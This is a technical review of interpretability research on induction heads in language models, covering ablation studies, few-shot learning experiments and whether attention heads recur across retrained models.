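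The timing is also much less precise in the full-scale models. They have snapshots only at doubling intervals, which for the four smallest means at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. The small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, which makes a match in timing much harder to dismiss.

Şahin and colleagues provide better evidence that the phase change depends on copying. Their model trained without the copyable tokens had no sudden rise in the score, and its strongest prefix-matching head developed gradually. To check whether the cause was having less to learn from, they trained another model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 steps, this model continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained without copyable tokens.

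### What the ablations found

A head's effect on the score is the score after ablation minus the score before. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 | |
| Without an induction head | 3.05 | 2.95 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Without another head | 3.30 | 2.80 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

Removing the induction head hurts the model mostly at token 500, where there is more earlier text to copy from, so the score falls. Removing the other head hurts the model at both positions, but the score rises.

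Olsson and colleagues found both effects. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablating most of the other heads increased the score.

Ablating part of a model can improve its in-context learning score, which is the difference between its losses at token 50 and token 500. One proposed explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from something earlier in the text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, copying can partly compensate, but only where there is something to copy. The loss therefore rises more at token 50 than at token 500, and the difference between them grows. Anyone who uses this score should also report both losses, because the score alone can't distinguish a model that has become better at using context from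 one that has become worse at predicting without it.

The problems with zero ablation are probably less serious for the attention-only results than for most others. With frozen attention weights and no MLPs, an unusual input can disrupt little in the later layers. If a head adds a constant vector, removing it should affect tokens 50 and 500 similarly, so much of the effect should cancel out of the score. The researchers also ablated every head, which let them compare induction heads with all the others in the same model. Later studies often use a more formal control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses an equal number of random heads.

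They also tested whether removing a head undid the phase change more generally. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change, then compared these changes with those caused by ablating a head. Removing an induction head tended to move the losses in the opposite direction to the phase change, as expected if the head was responsible for part of it. This test uses far more information than the difference in loss between two positions.

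Two heads were exceptions. The six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, but ablating it also had an effect like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one of the induction heads changed the score in the opposite direction from ablating the others. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either result.

Ablations are generally harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift the input to an MLP enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Conversely, if an MLP uses two heads but works reasonably well with either one, removing them one at a time will make both look dispensable. Similar heads can mask each other's importance in attention-only models too, because layer normalisation rescales whatever remains.

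### The smeared-key experiment

Ablations show what a trained model depends on, but they can't show what made the score rise during training. For that, the researchers turned to the altered architecture that lets a single layer do induction by blending each position's key with its predecessor's:

k_j^h ← σ(α^h) k_j^h + (1 − σ(α^h)) k_{j−1}^h

Here k_j^h is the key of head h at position j, and α^h is a learned number for each head, which the function σ converts to a proportion between 0 and 1. The head works normally when this proportion is 1. When it is 0, the head matches only on the preceding token's key, so it can do induction without a previous-token head.

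Olsson and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models with this "smeared key" alongside ordinary models that were otherwise identical. If induction drives the rise in the score, the one-layer model should go through a phase change, and the two-layer model might go through it earlier. If induction were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model now had a phase change, and the two-layer model had it earlier than usual.

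This is stronger evidence than timing because the researchers made induction easier and the rise in the score shifted with that change. It also helps address the most worrying alternative explanation, that the score rises because models are learning to combine layers in general. A one-layer model has no other layer to combine with, so this can't explain the rise in its score.

The experiment does not isolate induction perfectly, since a smeared key could help with anything that depends on pairs of adjacent tokens. It also shows only that this small change is enough for a large improvement. The researchers acknowledge that a bigger model might achieve the same thing in other ways, or change its method later in training.

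Other changes to the architecture can make induction heads less necessary. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate, built-in copying head. Measured on random sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The new models were nevertheless better at copying, so counting induction heads is a poor way to compare copying ability across architectures.

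### How the researchers graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues distinguish between the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as the score measures it, and the claim that they account for most of it. They grade the evidence for each by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
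| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" seems to grade its evidence for small models fairly, at least for the models it tested, each of which was trained only once. Its "medium" grade looks generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That claim rests mainly on the similarity between large and small models, and on induction heads forming at about the same time as in-context learning improves, which could be observed only coarsely. The paper also gives a plausible reason why the similarity might mislead. Larger models have many more heads, so other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could form during the same phase change and together contribute more than induction does.

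## Induction heads and few-shot learning in larger models

Olsson and colleagues ran ablations only on models with up to six layers, and they measured loss on ordinary text. Induction heads might explain the drop in loss without explaining few-shot learning, which is what "in-context learning" usually means in work on larger models. Researchers have since tested directly whether induction heads explain few-shot learning, with conflicting results.

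### Removing the top-scoring heads from two large models

Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and ablated the top 1% or 3%. That is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. They used mean ablation, averaging over samples of English text. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

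Most of the tasks were designed to make the model rely on the examples in the prompt. In one, the prompt labels a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, the labels depend on categories of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels are arbitrary, and without examples both models get about 50% on the two-label tasks, which is chance. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 10 examples for two-label tasks and 20 for four-label tasks.

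| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 80.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 | 54.8 | 74.6 |

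The largest drop from removing 1% of heads, 31.6 points in the first row, is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 32%. It eliminated roughly three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. InternLM2-20B lost at most 18.2 points with 1% of heads removed.

Crosbie and Shutova also used standard language tasks, where they measured the benefit of examples as ten-shot accuracy minus accuracy with no examples. When they removed the top-scoring 1% of heads from Llama-3-8B, this benefit fell by 63.8% on a task that involved distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% when they removed random heads. On a sentiment task it fell by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate-speech detection, however, removing the top-scoring heads was not clearly worse than removing random ones.

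To test whether these heads matter because of induction, the researchers blocked part of their attention instead of removing them. Tokens could no longer attend to whatever had followed earlier tokens of the same kind, such as the labels that followed earlier colons. This usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and more in InternLM2-20B. With 3% of heads blocked in InternLM2-20B, accuracy on repeated letters fell to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed.

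Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern. But a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a blocked head attends more to other tokens and writes information from them. This could easily do more harm than an average output. Blocking also hides the example labels, so it would disable any head that uses those labels, whether or not it finds them by induction.

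The ablations are still good evidence that something about these heads matters for few-shot accuracy. The control rules out the possibility that ablating any heads in those layers would have the same effect. But heads with high prefix-matching scores may also tend to do some other job, and few-shot accuracy may depend on that job instead of prefix matching.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined one such job. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples. The heads that supply this vector are called function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt score each head in three steps:

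1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples.
2. Shuffle the answers within those prompts, so that the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

A head's function-vector score is the average rise across tasks. The researchers calculated it for 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from EleutherAI's Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They then removed between 1% and 20% of heads according to each score and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks.

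In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects. In larger models, removing function-vector heads did much more damage, and the gap widened with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova.

That agreement could come from heads that do both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each score, seven models had no heads in common and the other five had an overlap of 5–15%. A lack of overlap is less informative in small models, and four of the models have 144 heads or fewer, so their top 2% is at most three heads. The percentiles are more useful. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the top 10%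 of heads by induction score will therefore probably also remove some important function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while protecting the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads. When they protected the top induction heads instead, removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Some of the effect that Crosbie and Shutova attributed to induction may therefore have come from heads that also carry information about the task, although neither of their models was among these 12.

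The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. They scored and tested the heads on different tasks, which avoids the most direct circularity, but all the tasks were few-shot. The difference in how the heads were chosen would not explain why removing the remaining induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

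The choice of outcome measure matters even more than the overlap. The ranking reversed on the in-context learning score, which compares loss early and late in a text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as model size increased. In the smallest models, removing either type did no more damage than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, but they used zero ablation and did not exempt any heads from removal.

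Few-shot tasks also differ in how much copying from the prompt can help. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with invented labels, the correct label always appears among the examples, so a model can answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Induction heads should be especially useful for this, and less useful when a task requires a word the prompt doesn't contain.

Induction heads might still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to improve, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require interfering with induction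 during training.

### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) left copyable tokens out of the loss, using a training method they called HAPAX. They described it in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, the November 2025 first version of a paper that has since been revised and retitled. By the end of training, the one-billion-parameter HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences.

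They then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, which require the model to produce an answer itself, such as a country's capital. If this ability depended on first learning to copy, the HAPAX model should have done badly on most of them. It averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. In the revised version, Şahin and colleagues report that it did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the models' results differed by a statistically significant amount. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for these tasks.

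Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score points by copying it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the right answer. The HAPAX model now did better on 26 of 28 tasks with a significant difference. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer withheld | HAPAX, answer withheld |
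|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and relations (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Translating single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Classifying or answering from sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

Withholding the answer creates the opposite bias. If a task has only two labels, all five examples then show the wrong one, and a model that follows them will be wrong. The ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7% for this reason, so the drop is weak evidence of whether it understood the task. The first two rows are better evidence, because withholding the answer made almost no difference there. The HAPAX model did better in both, although neither model could translate well.

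Results were similar for a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard test and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. Learning to copy therefore does not seem necessary for learning abstractive tasks, at least at these sizes. Performance did suffer on tasks where the model must pick its answer out of the prompt. For example, accuracy at choosing the first of three listed items fell from 94.9% to 19.1% in the one-billion-parameter model.

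HAPAX training reduced prefix matching in the heads but did not eliminate it. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Two further runs of each kind gave 8 and 9 such heads with ordinary training, and 1 and 2 with HAPAX. In the original pair of models, the ten highest-scoring heads averaged 61% with ordinary training and 40% with HAPAX.

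Şahin and colleagues think some of this remaining attention is a by-product of previous-token heads, which a model may need for other purposes, such as assembling words from pieces. They took a partly trained model's output at a layer containing such a head and inserted it into an untrained model. The untrained model's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so a weak form of prefix matching can arise without any training for it.

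They also ablated the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads one at a time while it continued a repeated random sequence. For six of the heads, this made the correct token more likely, so those heads had been suppressing it. The ordinary model had two such heads among its top ten.

The training rule favors heads like these. Suppose B followed A earlier in the text, and A now occurs again. If the next token is B, its loss is left out of training. The loss counts only when the next token is something other than B, so the model can lower its loss by finding B and making it less likely. HAPAX therefore rewards the first half of induction, finding the earlier match, but reverses the second half, copying the token that followed. The experiment shows that abstractive few-shot learning can develop with little copying, but not that it can develop without prefix matching. It also clearly shows that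 heads with high prefix-matching scores can do the opposite of copying.

### Heads that copy meanings

Some heads copy without matching exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. A tokeniser may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to be copied, an ordinary induction head attends to "w", but a concept induction head attends to "wing", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

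The researchers found these heads by activation patching. Their prompt contained random tokens, then a word such as "waxwing", whose first two tokens are "w" and "ax", then the same random tokens again. They took a head's output at the last random token, just before the word would repeat, and inserted it into a prompt whose first half was unrelated. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had probably carried the whole word. When they replaced the words with strings of random tokens, the largest effect on the second token was at most a third as large, so these heads do more than copy a list of tokens.

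The standard prefix-matching test would miss most of these heads because it uses random tokens, which have no joint meaning to copy. Feucht and colleagues report scores of up to 0.20 for these heads on a similar measure, below the 0.3 threshold that some researchers use.

Researchers tested the heads by giving models a list of ten words followed by a matching list to complete. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept induction heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms, but not on exact copying. Removing ordinary induction heads left the model unable to copy nonsense tokens reliably, but largely preserved its performance on the tasks about meaning. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing ordinary induction heads from Pythia-6.9B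 were less clear.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that heads for verbatim copying are less useful for few-shot tasks than concept and function-vector heads, which may help explain why removing induction heads had so little effect in the few-shot tests. In each of the two Llama models they studied, the same head ranked first as a concept induction head and as a function-vector head, but the two groups of heads affected translation differently. When they moved the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one, Llama-2-7B gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads between prompts changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

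### Why a small ablation effect is hard to interpret

Llama-2-7B could still copy English words after Feucht and colleagues removed either group of heads on its own. The model can probably copy a familiar word using either its tokens or its meaning. If so, an experiment that removed only the ordinary induction heads could miss their role in copying English. Removing both groups at once would test this explanation more directly.

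The same problem affects single heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, took the head with the highest prefix-matching score in each of eight small open models, set its output to zero, and measured the effect on a synthetic copying task. In the table, a positive effect means the model benefited less from the earlier copy. The comparison column gives the number of standard deviations between the head's effect and the average for 24 random heads.

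| Model | Top score | Effect of removing the head | Compared with random heads | Effect of removing the same layer's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 | 0.935 | −0.06 | −1.5 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.47 | 9.6 | 0.14 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.41 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
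| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.65 | 4.2 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.09 | 2.1 | −0.27 |

Every model has a head with a very high score, but the effect of removing it was statistically significant only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In the other five models, removing the MLP did more damage than removing the head. Zeroing an MLP can disrupt later heads that rely on it, so this doesn't mean the MLP performs induction.

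Across the eight models, those with higher top scores tended to gain more from context, but the correlation was not significant (Spearman's ρ = 0.57, p = 0.139). With so few models, and scores only between 0.87 and 0.98, the test had little chance of detecting a link. The result does not support using the top score to predict how well a model copies, but it is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

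A head with a high score can have a small ablation effect because it contributes little, because other heads already do the same thing (redundancy), or because other heads change what they do once it is removed (compensation).

Suppose heads X and Y each add 3 to the logit of the correct token, which leads its nearest rival by 4. Removing X reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right and accuracy does not change. Removing both leaves the correct token 2 behind. X and Y are redundant, but measuring logits instead of accuracy still shows that X contributed 3. Now suppose that Y adds 5 instead of 3 when X is missing. Removing X then reduces the lead only from 4 to 3, so even the change in logits shows just a third of X's normal contribution.

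Crosbie and Shutova's results are consistent with redundancy or compensation. On the four-label word pairs, removing the top 1% of heads lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy by 2.1 points, but removing the top 3% lowered it by 25.6, about twelve times as much for three times as many heads. Lower-ranked heads may have done the work of the top 1% when only those were removed. But the lower-ranked heads may instead do something different that matters more for this task. Accuracy can also fall suddenly once a model no longer scores the right answer above a wrong one.

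Comparing a head with random heads shows whether the effect of ablating it is unusual, but not whether other heads compensated for its loss. To test for compensation, researchers can ablate similar heads together and record the remaining heads' outputs before and after the ablation. Holding those outputs at their original values prevents the heads from compensating. Pattern-preserving ablations do this only in part, because they fix the attention patterns but not the outputs.

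Models can also work around an intervention during training. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried penalizing prefix-matching attention on repeated text. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to continue random sequences. Its heads attended one position past the usual target, where a previous-token head could have stored the token they needed. A model with low prefix-matching scores in every head may therefore still be able to copy. In a smaller model, the researchers reset any head whose score rose above 0.3, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

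## The same attention heads in retrained models

Head numbers are arbitrary because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. If heads 2 and 3 in a layer swapped all their weights, the model's predictions would stay the same. A head's layer is more informative than its number, because a head can use only the outputs of earlier layers. To find out whether a retrained model contains the same head, researchers first have to define "the same".

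### Five kinds of correspondence

Every brain is unique, so neuroscientists group cells by properties such as which genes they express, what they connect to and how they fire. Trott applies this approach to language models, proposing five "axes of correspondence" for their components.

| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The component does the same job | Ablating the head makes both models worse at continuing repeated text |
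| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training | The head forms after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | It is at a similar depth | The head is in layer 3 of 6 in one model and layer 12 of 24 in the other |
| Relational | It interacts with similar components | An induction head in a later layer uses the head's output |
| Configurational | Its weights have a similar geometry | The head's weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

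Trott considers only the functional axis necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes makes the claim more convincing, and disagreement can be informative, for example if two heads do the same job but form at different times. There is some evidence for induction heads matching across models on the first four axes, but Trott knows of no study that has tested them on the configurational axis.

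### When previous-token heads form

Trott then tested two of the axes, developmental and positional, on previous-token heads, which were a deliberately easy case. The test used models from the Pythia family, to which *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and examined all 36 models at 16 checkpoints. Runs with different seeds differ in both their initial weights and the order of their training data.

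The models read sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R_h = 1/(n−1) · Σ A_h(i, i−1), summed over i from 2 to n

where A_h(i, i−1) is the head's attention from token i to the token before it. If those weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 in a four-token sentence, the head scores 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 20-token sentence would score about 0.14.

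At all four sizes, the highest score in the model began to rise sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott plotted this score against training step for each model and correlated the curves for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

Two curves that both start low and end high will correlate somewhat even if their timing differs. If one curve jumped from a low value to a high one at step 1,000 and the other did so at the next checkpoint, their correlation over the 16 checkpoints would be about 0.86, so an average of 0.99 indicates close agreement. But the checkpoints before step 1,000 are at roughly doubling intervals, so a head that formed at step 600 would look simultaneous with one that formed at step 950. The models also shared a dataset and a training length, so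 a different training recipe might change the timing.

Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks. The peaks may be higher partly because larger models have more heads, and so many more chances to produce one very high score. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, while Pythia-14M has 24.

The heads' position was less consistent. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and position varied even more across model sizes. The results on position also changed when Trott divided previous-token attention by each token's attention to itself, but the results on timing did not.

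Trott did not test what the heads do, and calls the measurement "a purely behavioral assessment". The measurement shows that heads with this attention pattern reliably form at about the same time in Pythia models, but later layers might use the heads' output differently in each model.

### Matching every head in a layer

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in a model instead of looking for one kind. They used 26 configurations. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two optimizers (the procedures that adjust weights during training). The other two are 12-layer models with the GPT-2 small design, one for each optimizer. They trained 50 refits of each smaller configuration and 5 of each 12-layer one, for a total of 1,210 models.

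Their stability score measures how closely other refits reproduce a head's attention pattern:

1. Choose one refit as the anchor, and pick a head in it. Run the model on a prompt and write out all of the head's attention weights as one long list.
2. Do the same for every head in the same layer of another refit. Calculate the cosine similarity of each list with the anchor's list, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
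3. Average each pair's similarity over 100 prompts.
4. Keep only the highest average, which belongs to the best-matching head in that refit.
5. Repeat this for all the other refits and average the results.

With N refits, the stability of head i in anchor m is therefore

S_i = 1/(N−1) · Σ max_j s(i, j), summed over every refit n other than m

where s(i, j) is the average similarity from step 3 and j runs over the heads in the same layer of refit n.

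This invented example uses a single three-token prompt. The table omits the first token's attention weight, which is 1 in every head because that token can attend only to itself.

| Head | Token 2 to 1 | Token 2 to itself | Token 3 to 1 | Token 3 to 2 | Token 3 to itself | Similarity to anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Candidate X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
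| Candidate Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

Candidate X is the best match, so this refit contributes 0.99. If the best match in a second refit has a similarity of 0.81, the anchor head's stability is 0.90. The calculation does not use head numbers.

### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers. Other deep configurations had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

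Bali and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but only slightly more stable in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Prediction quality hardly changed. Developers commonly train large language models with this kind of weight decay, so the AdamW results are probably the better guide to models in use.

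The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights (W_Q) tended to be less stable. The correlation between weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, but ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. The reported values of exactly 1 or −1 for the two-layer models are uninformative because any two points lie on a straight line. AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which fits the idea that growing weights make heads diverge, but it could also improve stability in some other way.

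Bali and colleagues also conclude that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers. They zeroed each head in the anchor model, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated this damage with stability within each layer. The evidence is weak because the correlations were small and noisy, with a negative trend. In a layer of eight heads, a correlation would need to be stronger than about −0.7 to be statistically significant on its own. If the finding were true, it would matter a great deal, because the heads most worth explaining would often be the hardest to find again.

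### Similarity that does not reflect a shared head

In the invented example, candidate Y has a similarity of 0.68 even though it always attends to the first token while the anchor attends mostly to the previous one. This is partly because the prompt is so short. A perfect previous-token head and a perfect first-token head agree on the first two tokens, so their similarity over n tokens is 2/n, which is 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Some of the fall in stability with longer prompts may therefore come from this arithmetic, although Bali and colleagues attribute it to greater variability in how tokens interact. The main results should be less affected because they come from prompts of 15 to 80 tokens.

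A more serious problem is that many heads attend mostly to the first token, regardless of the text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average, meaning that removing them in specific contexts hardly changes accuracy on a standard knowledge test. If two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 10% to different tokens, their similarity is about 0.99, so a high stability score may mean only that both heads are inactive.

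Choosing the best match also raises the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the maximum of many comparisons tends to be high even when the things compared are unrelated, and that it rises with the number of comparisons. A layer with 16 heads has twice as many candidates as a layer with 8, which might help explain why Bali and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap between stable and unstable layers in the 16-head models. Several anchor heads can also share one best match, so high scores don't show that two refits have the same number of heads of each kind.

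Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly shuffling which inputs correspond, recalculating the same maximum each time, and counting only similarity above the level that shuffling produces. For attention, one could compare a head's pattern on one prompt with the candidates' patterns on other prompts of the same length. But a previous-token head attends the same way on every prompt, so shuffling would not reduce its similarity, and anyone using this correction would mistake a real match for chance.

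A better baseline for such heads is the similarity between different heads in the same layer. Bali and colleagues measured this too, and found that heads in early and late layers are more alike than heads in middle layers. Almost any head in an early layer would then match any other fairly well. A similarity of 0.70 between specialised heads in a middle layer could therefore be better evidence of a shared mechanism than 0.90 in a layer where all the heads are alike.

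All these problems make the scores too high, so they don't undermine the finding that many middle-layer heads lack a close match in other retrained models. But they make it harder to say that early heads recur more reliably than middle ones.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which makes sense because retrained models with similar predictions need to be similar somewhere before the output. However, Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with a different measure, centered kernel alignment, so the scores are not directly comparable. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure can give unrelated representations a positive score, especially when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of samples.

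### How one head can recur when most do not

Trott found great regularity and Bali and colleagues found a good deal of variation, but the findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Trott followed only the highest previous-token score in each model, while Bali and colleagues averaged over every head in a layer. If one head in a layer of eight has a perfect match in every refit and the other seven have a stability of 0.66, the layer average is only 0.70. A layer with that average could therefore contain a previous-token head that recurs reliably.

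Requiring matches to come from the same layer could also hide a recurring head. If one Pythia-14M seed has its strongest previous-token head in layer 3 and another has it in layer 4, the head would have no proper match. Bali and colleagues tested this by allowing matches from any layer. Scores rose only slightly, and part of the rise must come from having more candidates. Most best matches were still in the same layer, though in the middle of the model they were more often in neighbouring layers. Heads that move between layers therefore explain little of the dip.

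Individual heads may also be the wrong unit to compare. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weights of a four-layer model into small parts with specific roles, and found that the parts in attention layers typically span several heads. If two retrained models divide the same computation differently among their heads, matching them head by head would understate their similarity.

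### Similar attention with different effects

Like some of the high-scoring heads in the HAPAX experiment, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small makes the tokens it attends to less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when this head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases. The stability score would rate this head as identical to a copying head with the same attention pattern.

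Even attention patterns may match only on the prompts the researchers used. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models use a word such as "marinated" to determine the meaning of "lamb". In the main release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended from the noun to the word before it. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of". The first head finds modifiers and the second attends to the previous token, but they had looked much the same on the original sentences.

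Rivière and Trott then disabled these two heads by altering their query and key weights. This made the model's representations of ambiguous words less like human judgements of meaning, and disabling two other heads in the same layer had a smaller effect. They also found that attention to the modifier developed at similar times in all nine additional seeds. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of these seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. But they disabled heads only in the main releases, so they did not establish that the matching heads in the other seeds have the same function. Since the modifier usually came right before the noun, these may be largely the same heads that Trott measured, in which case the two studies are not independent evidence.

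He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, directly tested what attention heads do in ten training runs of Pythia-160M. One task used sentences like those about Mary and John in Li and Janson's experiment, where the right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. They took two prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. While the model read one prompt, they replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with those from the other. If the model then preferred the other prompt's answer, those heads carried the information that determined the answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the model's preference in this way on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

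| Smallest set of heads found | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

All ten runs were 91–99% accurate on the task. The 90% threshold might exaggerate small differences, but it can't account for all of the variation. In one run, a single head was enough on 99.4% of prompt pairs, while in another the best single head was enough on only 23.6%. Five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed were more consistent. Each needed two heads, although OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three.

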